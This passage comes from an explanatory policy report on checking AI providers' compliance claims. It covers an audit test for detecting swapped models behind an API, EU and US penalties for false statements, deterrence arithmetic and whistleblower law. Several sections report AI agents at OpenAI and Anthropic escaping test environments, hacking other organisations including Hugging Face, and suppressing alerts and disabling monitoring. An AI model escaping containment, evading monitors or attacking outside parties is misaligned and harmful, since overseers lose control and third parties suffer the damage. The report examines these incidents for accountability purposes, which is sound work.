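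*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test meant to distinguish a swapped model from an unusual but honest setting. The auditor sends 200 ordinary requests to the service and uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. An unusual setting tends to shift all the scores together, so the auditor adjusts for the overall shift. A swapped model leaves a few answers that are still surprising after the adjustment. The auditor flags the service if there are more of these than honest settings normally produce.

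The researchers tested this on 26 apparently honest services offering two open models, then simulated cheating by mixing in real answers from other models. The method wrongly flagged each honest service in at most 6.9% of audits. When 10% of the answers came from another model, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 situations, and 99% of the time in the median case. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

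The method was much worse at detecting a substitute that closely resembled the advertised model. With short answers, it missed a 10% swap to the previous version of the same model about two-thirds of the time in the main test. With longer answers from the developer's own platform, it never caught a 10% swap, even with 400 requests, and caught a 25% swap only 7% of the time. It also treats some compressed versions of a model as legitimate, so it may not reveal that a provider compressed its model after an audit.

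Older methods did worse in this comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a test that ranks each answer from the service among answers from the auditor's own copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The TokenRhythm researchers adjusted this test and another older one to tolerate the same range of honest settings, and found that neither ever detected a 10% swap with 200 requests. Because the researchers adapted the competing methods themselves, an independent comparison would be more convincing.

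A flag from a test like this justifies an investigation but doesn't prove fraud. Suppose an authority tests 1,000 services, 50 of which secretly swap 10% of their answers. With a detection rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag about 35 dishonest services and 48 honest ones. Repeating the test with new requests would clear honest services that were flagged by chance, but an honest service with an unusual setting might be flagged every time.

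The biggest limitation is that the auditor needs a copy of the advertised model. Customers can download Llama or Qwen, but not the models whose weights Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep private. For those, someone with access to the genuine model would have to run the test or supply the reference answers.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

None of these tools can establish that the chosen test measures what the law requires. Suppose the CV tool's provider tests it only on graduates applying for office jobs. An enclave could attest that the test ran correctly, a zero-knowledge proof could confirm every calculation, and the registry could show that customers get the same model. The 97% result would then be verified, but it would not show how the tool treats women applying for warehouse jobs.

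People have to judge which applicants, jobs and mistakes should count. A proof can show that a program calculated a ratio correctly, but not whether 95% is a fair pass mark, or whether shortlisting rates matter more than rejection rates among qualified people. Buyers may also be more impressed by a mathematically proved result and ask fewer questions about the test behind it. Regulators could reduce that risk by choosing the test themselves, as they do for car emissions, and publishing their reasons.

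### Cheaper measures

An authority with a limited budget may learn more from logs, inspections and employees than from advanced cryptography. No study seems to have compared what these methods uncover per euro, so the evidence comes mainly from other industries. The audit reforms in Gujarat led auditors to report far more honestly, and French inspectors exposed PIP's industrial silicone by visiting the factory, both without new technology.

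These methods are also better suited to the problems that proofs miss. An employee can tell an investigator that the team ran ten tests and published one, or that a manager told them to leave out warehouse jobs, and internal messages can show why. A cloud supplier's bill can show that a provider trained far more models than it disclosed. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and it extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. But these protections won't help much if employees don't trust them, which is one reason the disputed dismissals at OpenAI matter to outside auditors.

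Ordinary investigations can also fail because inspectors miss things or take bribes, companies forge logs, or the only employee who knows about a problem never comes forward. A daily cryptographic commitment to the logs would reveal later changes and cost almost nothing, so it makes sense even for a small provider. For the CV tool, an authority could add a surprise visit and a repeat test through an ordinary customer's account before it considered asking for a zero-knowledge proof.

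Proofs are more likely to be worth the effort when nobody will accept an inspector. For example, two rival governments that agreed to limit AI development might refuse to open their data centres to each other. Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify such limits.

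## What does a false compliance claim cost, and does that deter?

A provider that misreports a test result can be fined only if someone finds out. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover, while the AI safety laws of California and New York cap them at a few million dollars per violation. Whether these fines deter a provider depends on how much it would save by cheating and how likely it is to get caught, both of which are still guesswork for AI.

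### What the EU can fine

The amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, sets these limits:

| What the company did | Maximum fine | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request (Article 99(5)) | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | Since August 2025 |
| Broke a provider's duties for a high-risk system (Article 99(4)) | 3% or €15 million | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products |
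| Broke the rules for general-purpose models, or misled the Commission about one (Article 101) | 3% or €15 million | Since August 2026 |

Large companies face whichever figure is higher. Under Article 99, small companies face whichever is lower, and since July 2026 so do slightly larger ones. If the provider of the CV tool turns over €20 million, it risks at most €600,000 for breaking its duties and €200,000 for misleading an authority.

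Suppose a manager at that provider invents the 97%. Once the high-risk duties apply, putting the figure in the technical documentation breaches them, which carries the 3% limit. If the provider gives that file to an authority that requests it, it has also given a misleading answer, which carries the 1% limit. A false sentence in a voluntary model card is harder to punish under the Act, because Article 99(5) covers only replies to requests. An employer who relied on the card would probably have to use contract law or the general rules on misleading advertising.

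The percentages are maximums. Authorities have to consider whether the company acted intentionally, what it gained, how well it cooperated and whether it reported itself.

When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office imposes the fines. It can also charge a company that withholds information up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for a firm with an annual turnover of €10 billion. But it has only five years to act after a breach ends. A provider must keep its declaration of conformity for ten years, so an investigator could find proof of a lie in year seven, too late to fine anyone for it.

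### What authorities can inspect

Authorities have much better tools than buyers for catching a false claim. Under Article 74, they can get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training and test data. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and the other evidence has proved insufficient. The EU's general law on product checks, which the AI Act extends to AI systems, also lets them inspect premises without warning and buy products under a false identity. An authority could therefore pose as a small employer, open an account and send the CV tool some applications, and the provider would have no reason to treat that account differently.

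A company doesn't have to answer a "simple request" for information from the AI Office, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer and can be fined for leaving things out.

Article 80 deals with providers that wrongly exempt themselves from the high-risk rules. An authority with good reason to doubt an exemption evaluates the system and, if it is high-risk, sets a deadline for complying. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. A provider that called its ranking tool "preparatory" will say that it misread the exemption, and the authority would need something like an internal email to prove otherwise. Without such evidence, the worst likely result for the provider is having to comply late. Article 80 doesn't mention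 providers that claim their systems fall outside the list of sensitive uses altogether, so authorities would have to pursue them under their general powers.

If a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act, the authority can order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. This could cost the provider more than the fine.

### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

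As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

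The questions are about AI agents at both companies that escaped test environments and hacked other organisations, not about false compliance claims. It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and an agent's accidental escape does not clearly fit either category. Lawyers were already disputing this in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

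The replies to the Commission could matter more for compliance claims than the incidents do. If the Commission used its formal powers to ask, it can fine the company up to 3% of turnover for a misleading or incomplete answer.

### False statements about frontier AI in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans frontier developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The largest developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, are also barred from misstating how they follow their own published safety frameworks. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that a good-faith statement is exempt only if it was also reasonable, so a developer wouldn't be protected just because it sincerely believed the results of a careless test.

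The law covers only a narrow set of claims. The bill text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim about bias in a hiring tool would fall far below that threshold.

The section in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) sets a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only for large frontier developers. For the smallest company covered, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An earlier draft would have allowed $10 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under that section.

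New York's RAISE Act also bans false or misleading statements by frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Legislators cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). They wanted to bring the law closer to California's, so a company sued in New York will presumably argue good faith too. Only the state can sue. An oversight office in its financial regulator will evaluate the large developers (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

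California's law relies more on outsiders to notice problems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Outside groups can make such accusations from published documents, but they can't demand the test records that would settle the dispute.

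### "AI-washing" cases

US regulators have also used older laws against companies that exaggerate what their AI does, which lawyers call AI-washing. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000. Delphia had said its AI used clients' data to choose investments, but it didn't. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming AI completed customers' purchases. According to the charges, workers abroad completed most of the purchases by hand.

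The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has handled a case much closer to the CV tool. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had "zero gender or racial bias". IntelliVision agreed to an order not to repeat such claims but paid nothing. In 2025 the FTC reached a similar settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said tests on general text found it 53% accurate.

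The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking an existing order or rule, so a provider's first false claim about fairness may cost it little more than legal fees. These cases were also fairly easy to prove. The claim about Delphia was false if its AI didn't use the data, but a provider that reports only the best of ten test results can point to a real result.

### California's suit against OpenAI

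California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, alleging weak safeguards and misleading statements. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments. The state argues that these assurances were misleading, alleging that OpenAI broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. By OpenAI's account, it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

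The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The difference doesn't prove that OpenAI lied, since the two numbers may rest on different definitions of an incident. OpenAI's exact public wording will also matter a lot, because if it never said that 27 was the total, this would be closer to selective reporting.

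California had subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state complains that OpenAI answered with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports. It objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on any of these claims.

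The complaint's first page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The competition law doesn't require proof that a company meant to deceive, and it lets a court order changes to the business and the return of money. The penalty is $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeal court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on advertising, after the trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of misleading marketing messages about surgical mesh.

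Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

### The deterrence sum

Suppose a firm with a turnover of €10 billion can save €50 million by misreporting a test, perhaps because an honest result would force it to retrain its model and delay a launch. If the firm cares only about money, a fine deters it when:

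chance of getting caught × fine > €50 million

A 1% fine is €100 million, so it deters only if the chance of being fined is above 50%. A 3% fine is €300 million, so it deters if that chance is above about 17%.

These thresholds assume the authority imposes the maximum fine, which may be rare. The largest fine under the EU's data protection law, €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023, was a little over 1% of the company's yearly revenue, although the law allows 4%. At a quarter of the maximum, the firm's 3% fine falls to €75 million and the threshold rises to 67%. A quarter of the 1% fine is €25 million, which wouldn't deter the firm even if it were certain to get caught.

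Delay weakens a fine too. Volkswagen sold rigged cars from model year 2009 and admitted it in 2015. If our firm expects to pay in six years and can earn 8% a year on its money until then, the thresholds for the maximum fines rise from 50% to 79% and from 17% to 26%. But a firm that gets caught may have to retrain the model anyway. If it pays the fine immediately and also loses the whole €50 million saving, the thresholds fall to 33% and 14%.

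The best evidence on how often fraud is detected comes from financial fraud. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that in normal times only about a third of frauds at large US companies come to light. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as a natural experiment. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny, which exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. At a one-in-three detection rate, the maximum 3% fine would deter our firm and the maximum 1% fine would not. But a third is probably too high for many AI claims, because investors, journalists and short sellers watch a listed company's accounts constantly, while hardly anyone watches the shortlisting rates of a CV tool.

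The gap between the two fines can also make forgery cheaper than honesty. Suppose the firm has already broken its duties, and an authority asks for the records that prove it. If the firm answers truthfully, it owes €300 million. If it sends forged records and gets caught, it might owe both fines, €400 million. Forgery is then cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 75%. Authorities can weaken this incentive by giving a large discount for honesty. If a truthful answer halved the fine to €150 million, forgery would be cheaper only if the chance of getting caught were below about 38%.

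By this calculation, SB 53's penalties are too small to deter false claims. Even if every false statement were discovered, the state would have to prove more than 50 separate violations for the penalties to exceed a saving of 50 million, ignoring exchange rates.

### What the sum leaves out

A fine is often only part of the cost. If the firm makes €200 million a year from the product in the EU, a six-month withdrawal would cost it another €100 million. The maximum 1% fine would then deter at a 25% chance of detection, and the 3% fine at 12.5%. The threat of withdrawal is less serious for software than for a drug or a car, because a provider may be able to fix its product and return to the market within weeks.

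Civil claims can also exceed the fine. Volkswagen's fines and compensation have cost it more than €32 billion. Its American customers could show that they had paid for cleaner cars than they received. A rejected job applicant would first have to learn that a CV tool was used, then show that a fair tool would have treated them differently. Employers who bought the tool have an easier claim because they can point to the promised 95%.

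The AI Act's percentage fines fall on the company, and a manager who invented a false compliance figure may have collected a bonus and left before the company pays. Managers can also be convicted of crimes, as four former Volkswagen managers were for fraud, but prosecutors have to prove what each person knew. The charges against Nate's founder and Florida's decision to name Altman suggest that US authorities are willing to pursue individuals over claims about AI.

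Damage to reputation may matter more than all of these, or hardly at all. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 US companies that regulators had pursued for false accounts. It measured their loss of reputation by the fall in their share prices that other causes didn't explain, and found that this loss was about 7.5 times all their legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that when companies broke environmental rules, the fall in their share prices roughly equalled their legal costs, so the damage to reputation was negligible.

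Fear of losing its reputation should deter a company less when the people it harms are not its customers. Investors who have been lied to can take their money elsewhere, but people who live near a polluting factory mostly don't buy from it. A biased CV-screening tool is like the factory, because the applicants it rejects never bought it. Reputation should work better if employers fear being sued for using the tool, or if the false claim is about something buyers care about, such as security.

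### How false claims come to light

Auditors and regulators expose fewer corporate frauds than one might expect. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about one in six, journalists and industry regulators about one in eight each, auditors about one in ten, and the SEC fewer than that. No group exposed a majority, so a company that has fooled its auditor could still be exposed by many other people.

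Cases in the AI industry and its nearest parallels have come to light in equally varied ways. University researchers exposed Volkswagen, surgeons exposed PIP, ordinary users exposed the Llama 4 Maverick swap, and reporters with internal documents exposed Meta's clean-up of regulators' searches. An accident exposed the gap between what OpenAI said about its test environments and what its agents could do. Rivals have a motive to test each other's products and often have the skill, but readers have to allow for their interest in the result, as with Cohere's criticism of Chatbot Arena.

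Most of these people noticed something wrong with the product. That works for a car or a chatbot that anyone can test, but much less well for nine unpublished bias tests, because the engineers who ran them may be the only people who know about them. Insiders are therefore likely to be the main source of information about selective reporting.

Employees who expose fraud take a considerable risk. In about four-fifths of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee, that person reported being fired, pushed out or given a very different job. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. Under a US law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money the government recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed about two-fifths of the frauds, compared with about one in seven in other industries.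 Healthcare also differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

### What protects an employee who reports

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. They can report to their employer or directly to an authority. If the company then punishes them, it has to prove it had another reason. The directive protects going to the press only in certain situations, such as when an authority has failed to act on an earlier report. An engineer at the CV tool's provider who sent the nine missing tests to an authority after the duties start would be well protected, at least in law.

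California's protection is narrower. The California Legislature's *SB 53* covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. Whatever OpenAI's dismissed researchers told METR, if anything, an employee who took concerns to an outside evaluator might have to rely on other laws.

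The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation, the court can shift the burden of proof to the employer, issue a quick temporary order, and award lawyers' fees, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. But an anonymous channel does little to hide an employee's identity if only three people knew about the test.

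Neither the directive nor SB 53 offers whistleblowers a reward. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, but only for breaches of securities law. Someone who reports that a listed AI company misled its investors with a false test result could therefore receive a large award, but would get only protection for reporting the same result to an EU authority.

### Do penalties make companies say less?

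If penalties for misstatement are heavy, a company may disclose less, because it can't be punished for a false statement it never made. Its lawyers may tell it to publish a shorter model card and replace "we test every model for bias before release" with "we take fairness seriously". They could point to the California complaint, which cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state would have had less to quote if OpenAI had not reported this.

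There is some evidence for this from financial reporting. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, examined 827 US lawsuits over companies' disclosures and found that the companies gave investors less information afterwards. In 1995 Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over honest forecasts that turned out wrong. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology companies then issued more forecasts, though they couldn't rule out every other cause. These were voluntary statements about the future, which companies can drop much more easily than a test result that the law requires.

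Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated the same question about SB 53. One view was that AI companies already have reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another was that the penalty does more good than harm as long as the law also forces companies to say something detailed. The first view fits the transparency index, in which only four of 13 companies published their risk test results at release, before any of these penalties applied.

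The second point depends on how much detail the law demands. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them for not following it, but largely lets them decide how specific their promises are. It is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate testing" than a promise to run a named test before every release. Anyone could look for this effect by counting the promises that an outsider could check in the frameworks companies published before 2026 and in the current ones.

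The good-faith exception is meant to protect companies that report honestly but turn out to be wrong. It would do this better if it favoured companies that kept dated records of every test they ran, since those records are the best evidence of what the company believed at the time. Silence is less of a problem under the EU's high-risk rules, because a provider has to file "all test reports" and can't lawfully file none. But it can still run fewer tests, so a minimum list of tests, in a standard or in the Commission's guidelines, would probably reduce silence more than lower fines would.
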